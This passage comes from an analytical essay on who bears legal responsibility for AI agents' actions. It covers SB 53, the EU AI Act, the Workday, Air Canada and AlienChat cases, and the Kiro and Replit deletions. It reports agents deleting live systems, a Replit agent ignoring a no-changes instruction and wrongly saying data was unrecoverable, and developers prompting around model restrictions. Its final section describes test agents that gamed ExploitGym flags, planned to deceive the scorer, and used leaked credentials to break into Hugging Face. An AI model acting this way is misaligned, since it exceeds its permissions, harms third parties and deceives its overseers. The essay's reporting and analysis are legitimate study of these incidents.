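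California's SB 53 does not require the firm to report anything, because the firm has not trained a frontier model. The developer probably does not have to report anything either, because nobody touched the model's weights or was injured, and the $400,000 loss is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. If the agent had deleted its logs to hide the break-in from the firm, that alone would not change the answer, because the fourth kind of incident covers only deception against the frontier developer.

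If the databases had held a hospital's prescriptions and a patient had received the wrong dose, the developer would find it much harder to avoid filing a report, because this would look like loss of control of a frontier model causing bodily injury. But the law does not define loss of control, so the developer could still argue that nobody lost control, since the firm had allowed the agent to run any command.

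The developer might also not know about the incident. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers it, but the firm has the agent's logs, and SB 53 does not require the firm to share them. The developer can, and probably should, require log sharing in its contract with the firm.

The model's training compute is twenty times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk, so Article 55 of the AI Act requires its developer to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, including serious harm to property or to a person's health. The Act sets no minimum loss, so the developer might have to report the original $400,000 break-in as well as a serious injury to the patient. The firm is the coding agent's provider,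 but it would not have to report the break-in under the rules for high-risk systems because a general coding agent is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Other laws in either place, such as those on data breaches, may impose duties on the firm, its customer or the supplier.

SB 53 includes a description that fits what the agent did, in which a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. This wording treats the model as the actor, but it has no effect here because the loss is too small. The EU Act treats the same event as an incident involving a system, without saying that the model attacked anyone. Neither law makes the model legally responsible; only people and organisations can owe a report or pay a penalty.

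### Where the duty should fall

The main practical argument for regulating developers is that there are few of them. One aim stated in SB 53's findings is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) adds that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own risk management and allows the government to verify their claims.

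Developers can also act early. They must publish their transparency reports by the time they deploy a model, and large developers must consider internal use before then, when no outside firm has built anything with the model. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they assess catastrophic risk. A company can usually tell in advance whether a training run will pass 10²⁶ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the thresholds by January 2027, favoring definitions that companies can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Because someone can write a new scaffold in an afternoon, a legal test for dangerous scaffolds would have trouble meeting either condition.

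Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes frontier models as systems that companies reuse across many applications. Test results for these models can be reused too. If a test shows that a model can find unknown flaws in software, everyone who builds on the model benefits from knowing this, and it would be wasteful for a thousand small firms to repeat the test.

These are good reasons to give developers duties, but they do not show that the model is the actor. The EU gives developers many of the same duties without describing incidents as the model's conduct.

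The argument against drawing the boundary at the model is that the harmful behaviour may come from what surrounds it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, discussed in the first section, places responsibility on the wrapper, and Nannini and colleagues would start by listing the agent's external actions. Either approach would direct attention to the twelve-person firm, which could have prevented the break-in by confining the agent to the customer's own files. The developer may not know that the firm had omitted this restriction.

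Test results also carry over from one setup to another less reliably for conduct than for capability. A model may be able to do much the same things in several good scaffolds, but whether an agent uses a password it finds may depend on its instructions and permissions, just as one model's compliance in the banking test depended on its harness.

Whether there was "no meaningful human oversight" depends on the interface and the customer as well as the model, although the law presents the conduct as the model's. If the firm's scaffold had asked for approval and the customer had clicked "yes" 200 times without reading the commands, an official would have to decide whether those clicks were meaningful oversight.

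For disasters on the scale these laws address, the model is probably a sensible place to start, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability can withhold the model from everyone. But the laws should go further. A short provision requiring firms like the one in the example to tell the developer when an agent causes serious harm would at least make the existing deadlines work. New York's proposals again focus mostly on developers. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a bill that would give regulators more authority over model development, require independent audits and potentially limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

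## Workday, Air Canada and AlienChat: courts on who acted

Laws such as SB 53 describe in advance what a model might do, but a court hearing a claim after something has gone wrong must decide which person or company is responsible. The defendant often replies that somebody or something else acted. Workday, which sells recruitment software, points to the employers who use it. Air Canada, as one tribunal understood its argument, pointed to its own chatbot. The developers of AlienChat, a Chinese companion app, blamed the language model they built on.

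### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's software and been rejected every time. He sent one application, to the insurer Unum, at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

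In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability. These laws cover employers and employment agencies. Workday replied that it was neither, because it only supplied software that employers used in their own hiring. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it did not support treating Workday as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting the argument that Workday was an agent, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

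In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claim to go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Her reasoning depends on the legal meaning of "agent", which is someone who acts on behalf of another (the principal), as a lawyer does when signing a contract for a client. The discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. Lin held that an outside company can be such an agent if an employer has delegated a traditional employer function to it, such as rejecting candidates.

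Workday argued at the hearing that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late and that it was wrong, since the statutes prohibit discrimination by employers and define employers to include agents. An appeals court had refused to hold individual supervisors liable, but partly because an employer that has to pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly stop it. Nobody had alleged that employers had that much control over Workday.

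She also asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor whose tool secretly screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that employers who did not know this could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be. The CJEU had worried about a similar gap in the SCHUFA case.

Lin did not think it mattered that Workday used software instead of people. In an earlier case, a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that gave men larger retirement payments than women. The appeals court asked what the employer had delegated to the administrator, not whether a clerk or a machine had done the calculations.

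### Two senses of "agent"

Lin found that Workday, the company, would be the employers' agent if Mobley's allegations were true, which a judge has to assume at this stage. She did not find that Workday's software is an agent in the sense used in AI research. The legal sense requires a principal, which the definitions in AI research do not, and it does not require goals or adaptation.

The order does examine the software to some extent. It distinguishes a program that applies an employer's criteria by rote from one that participates in the decision. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's agent. Nor is an e-mail provider whose service delivers the rejections. Workday's tools were different because, according to Mobley, they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

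A program can participate in this sense without being much of an agent. Suppose Workday had written a fixed formula that scores each applicant and rejects everyone below 70. The formula would produce the same scores whatever happened to the people it rejected, so it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test. A system can therefore fit either sense without fitting the other.

| Software | Agent in AI research? | Is its vendor the employer's legal agent? |
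|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter applicants by age | No | No, according to Lin |
| Fixed formula, designed by the vendor, that rejects low scorers | Probably not, since it does not adapt | Probably, if the employer has delegated the screening |
| AI system that plans and books interviews for applicants whom a recruiter has chosen | Yes, if it adjusts to the results | Probably not, since it has no part in choosing them |

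Lin dismissed several of Mobley's other claims. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for employers, and that Mobley had no facts to suggest it intended to discriminate. The main surviving claim is disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group whatever anyone intended. Mobley therefore does not have to prove that Workday or its software intended to discriminate.

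The ruling is also not evidence that the software rejected Mobley. The reply came within an hour, in the middle of the night, which suggests that a program sent it, but the program might have applied a simple rule that Unum had set, such as requiring a particular qualification. In that case Workday would look more like the spreadsheet vendor.

### One platform or three features?

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group. According to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 had until 7 March 2026 to join. More than 15,000 people joined.

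In June 2026, Lin refused most of another request to dismiss the case. Workday had argued that California law should not apply to people who lived and sought work elsewhere. The plaintiffs replied that Workday designed, trained and ran the tools at its California headquarters, so the scoring and rejections originated there. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, this was enough for the claims to proceed. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* quotes Workday's response that its tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and that customers keep full control.

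Workday made the same point to the court on 10 November 2026, when it opposed certifying nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It also divided the product, saying that two different companies built the three features the plaintiffs challenge and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses which to switch on and how to configure them. One feature compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters.

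This argument about boundaries could decide whether the plaintiffs can sue together. Thousands of applicants can challenge Workday's screening together if it is one practice, but if it is three features in thousands of configurations, each applicant may have to show which feature an employer used and what the recruiter did with the result. In 2024, Lin thought it plausible that the tools had a common discriminatory component, because so many unrelated employers had rejected Mobley, but the plaintiffs now need evidence of that component.

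Workday has a reasonable point. An employer that never switched on a feature did not use it to reject anyone, so a description of the whole platform could be too broad. But the features' separate origins matter less if an employer runs them together and relies on the combined result.

Mobley's complaint also quotes Workday's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". That is hard to reconcile with a product that takes no part in decisions, though Workday could reply that software carrying out an employer's rule does not make the decision. The difference between the two descriptions does not show why Workday chose either one. The hearing on the age group is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

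### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date on the ticket, but it linked to a page where the rule was that customers could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied six days after the death. Air Canada later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but refused the refund.

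British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024 (Rivers, 2024). Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity claim is therefore his interpretation of the airline's argument. That interpretation may be fair, but the decision does not show that Air Canada, which was represented by an employee, not a lawyer, ever argued that machines are legal persons.

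Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline much. In law, a principal is usually responsible for what an agent says while doing the job the principal gave it. If an Air Canada employee had made the same mistake on the telephone, the airline could hardly have avoided liability by telling Moffatt to seek the money from the employee.

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website, and saw no difference between information from a chatbot and information from an ordinary page. He then applied the usual test for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, gave misleading information without taking reasonable care, and caused a loss when Moffatt reasonably relied on it. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have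 received slightly too little.)

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers could not have known whether it was a language model or a set of prepared answers. His reasoning applies to either. In the legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. As a small-claims decision, it does not bind other courts, so its influence depends on how persuasive they find it.

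Attributing a chatbot's words to a company does not make the company liable for every mistake. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China cleared an AI company whose chatbot had given a false answer. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) reports that the company had used common methods to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. Air Canada, by contrast, gave a specific answer about its own refunds to a customer who had no reason to doubt it.

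Workday's defence and the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada are nearly opposites. Workday says its software is a tool and the customer acts. Air Canada, on his reading, treated its software as an actor that could take the blame. Both arguments shift responsibility away from the defendant. Neither court had to decide what the software really was to reject the argument before it, though Lin has so far rejected Workday's based only on allegations.

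### AlienChat and the system prompt

AlienChat let users create virtual companions and talk to them. Its developers, whom the press calls Wang and Li, launched it in 2023 using a foreign company's language model. When police detained them in April 2024, it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid. A Shanghai court convicted the two men in September 2025 of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one man to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months.

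Sun and colleagues use the AlienChat case to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. The defendants argued that the ability to write sexual content belonged to the model and that their app only gave users access to it. The court looked instead at what the developers had added, especially the system prompt, which falls outside Sun and colleagues' definition of the model.

The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), which draws on court documents, supports this account. The court found that the developers wrote and changed system prompts to get around the model's ethical restrictions. Wang's lawyer said the aim was to make the companion more intelligent and emotionally satisfying, but acknowledged that the prompt told the model to expect "explicit sexual content". He also said that the foreign models of the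 time were prone to pornographic replies, that users had steered the conversations, and that "we didn't develop the base model".

Investigators examined 12,495 chats from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene. Of the 150 users, 141 had at least one such chat. The content was common, but these figures can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's. That would require running the same model with a neutral prompt and comparing the results. If the obscene share fell from 29% to 2%, the developers' defence would look very weak. If it fell only to 25%, the model would explain most of the content, though the developers would still have chosen to keep selling it.

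The court relied on more than the prompt. It considered the output highly controllable and predictable and found that the developers had substantial control over it, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地首宗AI陪聊App涉黃案二審未宣判，開發者及營運者一審判囚4年及1年6個月* (2026) reports. The app also ranked popular characters and rewarded the users who created them. The developers had collected about 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

AlienChat's promotion had described the software very differently than the defence did. El País' *China abre la vía judicial para castigar a los creadores* (2026) quotes the app's social media account, which promised a future where AI was no longer "a simple tool" but had self-awareness and rights. This was probably just enthusiastic advertising, and there is no sign that the court gave it any weight.

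The appeal depended partly on what the developers had done. The first court had convicted them of producing obscene material, although prosecutors had charged them with disseminating it. Producing it suggests that the text was the developers' own work, whereas a person can disseminate text that somebody else wrote. The first court had accepted that private chats were not dissemination in the typical sense. On 3 December 2026, the appeal court nevertheless convicted the two men of both producing and disseminating, and left their sentences unchanged, according to the Beijing News report *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026). Press accounts that day gave no reasons for the change.

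Another Chinese court answered the argument about users more directly. In a case from Yuyao, six people who had modified a model to produce obscene pictures pointed out that customers chose the characters and typed the instructions. According to 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court replied that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. The judge said the defendants had turned the original model, a general-purpose tool with safety filters, into a tool for crime.

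Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, objected to the first AlienChat verdict. He argued that the developers had only provided a tool and at most helped users generate the content, and that it was questionable to punish helpers when nobody had charged the users. The objection is serious, especially in criminal law, where blaming the wrong person can mean years in prison. The best answer is that the developers set the instructions for every conversation, which a company that merely sells access to a general chatbot does not do.

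### Control, benefit and delegation

In each of these cases, the court could determine who had handed over a task, who controlled how the software performed it and who benefited, without deciding whether the software had goals. Employers allegedly handed Workday the job of screening applicants. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to answer its customers. Wang and Li wrote the prompt and collected the fees.

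Control and delegation mattered more than financial benefit. Lin based her ruling on the function that employers delegated, not on Workday's subscription income. Rivers did not ask how much the chatbot saved Air Canada. Profit mattered more in AlienChat because it was part of the offence.

China's Supreme People's Court has since turned this approach into general guidance. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China’s First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that the court, in its opinions of 7 September 2026, told judges to divide responsibility among developers, providers and users according to what each did, including their participation, precautions and profits. The software's degree of autonomy is one factor in deciding fault, so it affects how careful a company should have been, but it does not make the software another party to blame.

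A court that looks at who had control can also find the user liable. MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court held an individual liable for training and publishing image models based on a cartoon character, and cleared the platform that hosted them. The person who chose the character and trained the models would have escaped liability under a rule that always blamed the application's developer.

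### California's AB 316

California has gone further by removing one of these defences. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law does not itself create liability, so a person who sues for negligence still has to prove it. The defendant may still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another person or company.

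The defence that Rivers attributed to Air Canada would fail under this law. Workday's would not, because Workday attributes the decisions to its customers, not to software acting on its own. In the earlier example of a coding agent that broke into a supplier's server, the firm that sold the agent could not defend itself just by saying that the agent had acted on its own. But it could blame the model's developer, who could reply that the firm should have confined the agent to the customer's files.

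Because firms can still argue about foreseeability, part of the forbidden defence may return. A firm could say that no reasonable company would have expected its agent to look for passwords, which relies on much the same facts as saying that the agent acted autonomously. But the firm would then have to discuss its own conduct, such as what it tested and which permissions it gave, and that seems more useful than discussing the agent's autonomy.

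Connecticut has a narrower rule for employment. Mills reports that the state's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Lin's reasoning would let an applicant sue the vendor of the screening software as well as the employer.

### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts can consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

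Suppose company B sells an agent that controls home heating using company A's language model. One winter night the agent switches the heating off, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the homeowner's floor. B manufactured the agent, so it is liable if the agent was defective, and it can't avoid that liability by saying that the agent chose to switch the heating off.

A may also be liable, because the directive covers components, including intangible ones. The owner would have to show that A's model was itself defective and made B's product defective. A has a defence if the problem lay in B's design, for example because B had not set a minimum temperature. If both companies are liable, the owner can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost. B cannot defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if the defect came from an update that B controlled.

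Under the directive, a court therefore identifies the product and then looks for defective parts within it, without having to decide whether the model, the scaffold or the combination is an agent. The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property that people do not use exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. It would therefore not have helped Mobley, who alleges discrimination, or Moffatt, who lost only money. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can still be liable for that product.

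The Chinese guidance applies product liability more narrowly, only to AI in a physical form, such as a robot or a self-driving car. If B's agent ran only on a remote server, a homeowner in China would normally have to prove that B was at fault, while one in the EU would have to prove only that the agent was defective and had caused the damage.

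## Amazon's Kiro: an agent in the sales material, user error after an outage

Outside court, companies also explain who acted, and nobody can order them to hand over the logs. Amazon attributed an outage to user error in February 2026, after a newspaper linked it to Kiro, a coding product that Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), both uses and sells. Less than three months earlier, Amazon had advertised a new version of Kiro as a "virtual developer".

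### Thirteen hours or a brief event?

The *Financial Times* published its report late on 19 February, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, summarises what four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system without human intervention. Kiro determined that the best course was to delete and recreate the environment in which the system ran. This interrupted the system for 13 hours in parts of mainland China.

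Amazon published a reply the next day. It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which tracks customers' cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about the interruption. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions for a person or program) and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or with manual action. According to Jacobs, Amazon also said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

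The two accounts largely agree about which service failed and where, but they differ on how serious the failure was. Amazon called the interruption brief, but its reply gave no duration to replace the reported 13 hours. TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the most important point, the reported deletion.

Three employees also told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code, had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that this event took place in another part of Amazon. So the dispute seems to be about where in the company the outage happened, not whether it happened.

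### From "virtual developer" to "any developer tool"

Amazon introduced Kiro in July 2025 as an IDE, a program in which developers write and test code. *Introducing Kiro*, by Swaminathan and Singh, addressed developers who wanted to turn a quick prototype into a working product. In December, Amazon announced the "Kiro autonomous agent" in a press release, *The first three frontier agents revolutionize how you build, secure, and operate* (2025). David Yanacek, a senior AWS engineer, described the new agents to the trade publication ITPro in *AWS says ‘frontier agents’ are here*. Amazon also publishes instructions for users, including Kiro's *Security considerations*. *Kiro Chat Complete Documentation* contains a copy of some of these instructions from December 2025.

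| Text | Audience | Words for the product | Implied boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch post, July 2025 | Developers | An "agentic IDE that works alongside you" | Human-AI system, in which the developer takes part |
| Press release, December 2025 | Journalists and potential customers | "your virtual developer", "working independently" | Deployed system |
| Yanacek's interview, December 2025 | IT professionals | "an extension to your team, more so than a tool" | Deployed system, as a member of the team |
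| User instructions, December 2025 copy | People already using Kiro | An "agent" with an "autonomous execution mode" | Deployed system with its approval settings |
| Reply to the *Financial Times*, 20 February 2026 | The public | Comparable to "any developer tool (AI powered or not)" | Human-AI system, with the error on the human side |
| Security advice, updated June 2026 | People already using Kiro | "all actions performed by Kiro" | Deployed system for the actions, user for the responsibility |

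Quoting the press release and Amazon's reply side by side makes the change look sharper than it was. Seaman's *Introducing Kiro autonomous agent* distinguishes the new agent from the Kiro IDE and from Kiro CLI, which developers use by typing commands in a terminal. Amazon didn't say in its reply which version the engineers used. If they used the IDE, the press release was advertising a different product with the same name.

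In a longer announcement, Amazon also promised that the autonomous agent would submit its changes as pull requests, which are proposed edits that a developer can review before accepting. An agent limited to pull requests could not have deleted a live environment by itself. But in the same announcement, Amazon told customers to direct the agents towards a goal and let them "figure out how to achieve it", which is close to a textbook definition of an agent.

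### Does Kiro ask before it acts?

An AWS spokesperson defended the product by saying that "by default, Kiro requests authorization before taking any action", according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. Amazon's instructions for the IDE only partly support this, because the default mode, Autopilot, lets Kiro edit code across a project and make architectural decisions without asking for approval at each step. The December 2025 copy of the instructions already describes Autopilot this way, so Amazon did not add the description after the outage.

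The same instructions say that Kiro asks before it runs any command. Kiro's *Privacy and security*, updated in August 2026, states that in Autopilot most file edits, including deletions, take effect immediately, while commands need approval unless the user has marked them as trusted. The spokesperson's claim is therefore right about commands but wrong about most file edits. It is nearly right about Kiro CLI, which by default must ask before doing anything except reading files.

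Under the default settings, Kiro should have asked before deleting a cloud environment, since that would normally require a command. If it really acted without human intervention, then probably either somebody had relaxed those settings or Amazon's engineers were using a version with different defaults.

Developers can easily relax the approval requirements. In the December 2025 instructions, each request for approval comes with a "Run and Trust" button, which also approves similar commands in the future. Kiro checks only how a command begins. If a developer trusts everything that starts with "git", a common program for tracking changes to code, Kiro can also run a line that starts with a harmless git command and continues with one that deletes a folder, which the developer may never have knowingly agreed to.

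### Permissions and choices

The case for Amazon's explanation is strong. If the role had not allowed deleting the environment, the deletion would have failed, whatever Kiro proposed. An engineer with the same role could have deleted it by typing the wrong command. Some ordinary software also deletes and rebuilds things without an explicit instruction to do so. AWS CloudFormation, which sets up cloud resources from a written description, replaces some resources when it can't change them in place.

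However, CloudFormation follows published rules, and an engineer can ask for a list of the planned changes beforehand. An agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict, so the excess permissions in a broad role are much more likely to matter. Suppose a role permits 200 operations, five of which can destroy data. If an engineer uses it to run a script containing three harmless operations, anyone who reads the script can see that it won't use the destructive five. If the engineer instead asks an agent to fix a fault, its plan could include any of the 200.

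Whether Kiro chose to delete the environment depends on what the engineers asked for. If they told it to rebuild the environment, deletion was part of the instruction, and Kiro was doing roughly what CloudFormation does. If they told it to fix a fault and it picked deletion from several possible repairs, the choice was Kiro's. The phrase "determined that the best course of action" suggests that Kiro chose, but it comes from an anonymous source and could be a loose description. The original instruction, the record of approvals and the role's permissions would probably settle the question.

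If the second version is right, Amazon's "user error" could still be accurate, because the engineers should not have given an agent that much access to a live system. But the "not AI" part of Amazon's statement would not follow, since the deletion needed both a permission and something that chose to use it. In a warning against turning off approvals, Kiro's *Security considerations* attributes the actions to Kiro and the responsibility to the user: "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." A court can similarly hold a company liable for what its software does.

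Alexey Grigorev, a software engineer, took the blame for his own accident without denying that an AI agent had deleted the data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, reports that Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when a setup mistake on a new laptop led it to erase the live system, including years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish.

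One team at Amazon trusts an agent to diagnose faults in a live system but restricts what it may do. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes an agent on Kiro CLI that investigates faults in the service behind Kiro. In one case it produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and an engineer then decided what to do. About 97% of its tool calls only read information, which Somarouthu considers safe and reversible, and the team can require a check before the rest.

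### Whose user?

"User error" usually shifts blame from a vendor to a customer. Here the user was an Amazon engineer using an Amazon product on an Amazon service, so the phrase clears Kiro, which Amazon sells, but leaves the fault with the people and procedures in AWS. Those procedures go beyond the permissions given to one engineer. Jacobs reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that a senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution whether the fault was the engineer's or Kiro's, because a second engineer might notice excessive permissions or a plan to delete something.

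GeekWire points out that Amazon sells agentic tools to AWS customers, which makes stories about outages caused by AI especially unwelcome. That gives Amazon a motive to place the error outside the product, but it does not show that Amazon chose its explanation for that reason, since a company that had found a badly configured role would have written much the same reply.

Amazon's wording in a second case is harder to defend. In March 2026, the company met to review several outages of its shopping website. Nolan reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents and, citing CNBC, that the reference was deleted before the meeting. Amazon then said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". In the same statement, it said that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an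 AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon may have meant that its systems should have stopped one engineer's mistake from spreading so far. That failure would explain the size of the outage, but the AI's bad advice still helps explain the mistake. The deletion from the document does not establish a motive, since the original wording may have been wrong about the other incidents. The AI only gave advice and a person carried out the step, so Amazon could have said that the AI was not an agent, but it had much less reason to say that AI was unrelated to the cause.

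### Replit's deleted database

Replit, a company that lets customers build and host software by describing what they want, gave a different kind of explanation in July 2025. Its coding agent had deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was trying out the product. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. Afterwards, it wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

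Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the agent had deleted the data and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss plans without changing anything. Masad therefore named the agent as what had acted, and Replit's own platform as what should have prevented it. (The agent also produced a message saying that it had panicked, but a model's later explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.)

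This does not show that Replit was more honest than Amazon. Lemkin was a paying customer who had posted his instructions and the agent's replies online, so Replit could hardly have blamed him. Replit also ran the platform that had connected the agent to live data. Amazon, by contrast, said that an engineer there had permissions they should not have had.

### Calling ordinary software an agent

Before a sale, vendors often have the opposite incentive, to call a product an agent, because customers want to buy agents. The research firm Gartner calls it "agent washing" when vendors rename chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents without adding much ability to act. In June 2025 it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI did.

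Gartner's estimate is best treated as an informed guess, although the practice it describes is plausible. In its announcement, Gartner did not list the 130 companies or explain how it had tested them, and "thousands" is too vague to turn into a percentage. The announcement also included a survey of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, but this asked about their organisations' investments and cannot support the count. Gartner sells advice about which technology to buy, so it benefits if buyers think the market is confusing.

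Suppose a company sells software that sends a reminder when an invoice is 30 days late. The company adds a language model to write the reminders and renames the product a "collections agent". If the schedule stays the same no matter how customers respond, the product fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because it would not change what it does if reminders stopped working. The buyer has mostly lost money. But a buyer who has seen several such "agents" may assume the next one is equally limited and give it access to a bank account.

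### What vendors publish about agents

A buyer who wants to check is unlikely to find much published safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents (12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 products for business workflows). For 25 of the 30, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents they judged to have the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published evaluation of their safety when acting as agents.

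These counts measure what companies disclose, so some of the 25 may have run tests without publishing them. The sample also consists of well-known products, and the many smaller ones could be better or worse. Still, the gap is easy to explain, because almost all the agents in the index rely on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, whose developers publish long safety documents. A company that builds an agent can point its customers to those documents, but they can't cover which commands the finished product runs without asking for approval, or what happens when somebody gives it too broad a role.

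## The Hugging Face break-in: model, group of agents or test environment

The accidents at Amazon and Replit each involved one agent. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its *Incident Technical Report* on 26 August. On the same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, published a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI let them examine about 1,300 transcripts at its offices.

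### From impossible tasks to an attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a specific software flaw. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, with the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work switched off. Some ran for days.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all of them fetched software packages from the same internal service. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used this service to leave a message asking for help, and others found it and replied. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board by 13 July.

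The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw. They began looking for ways to deceive it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

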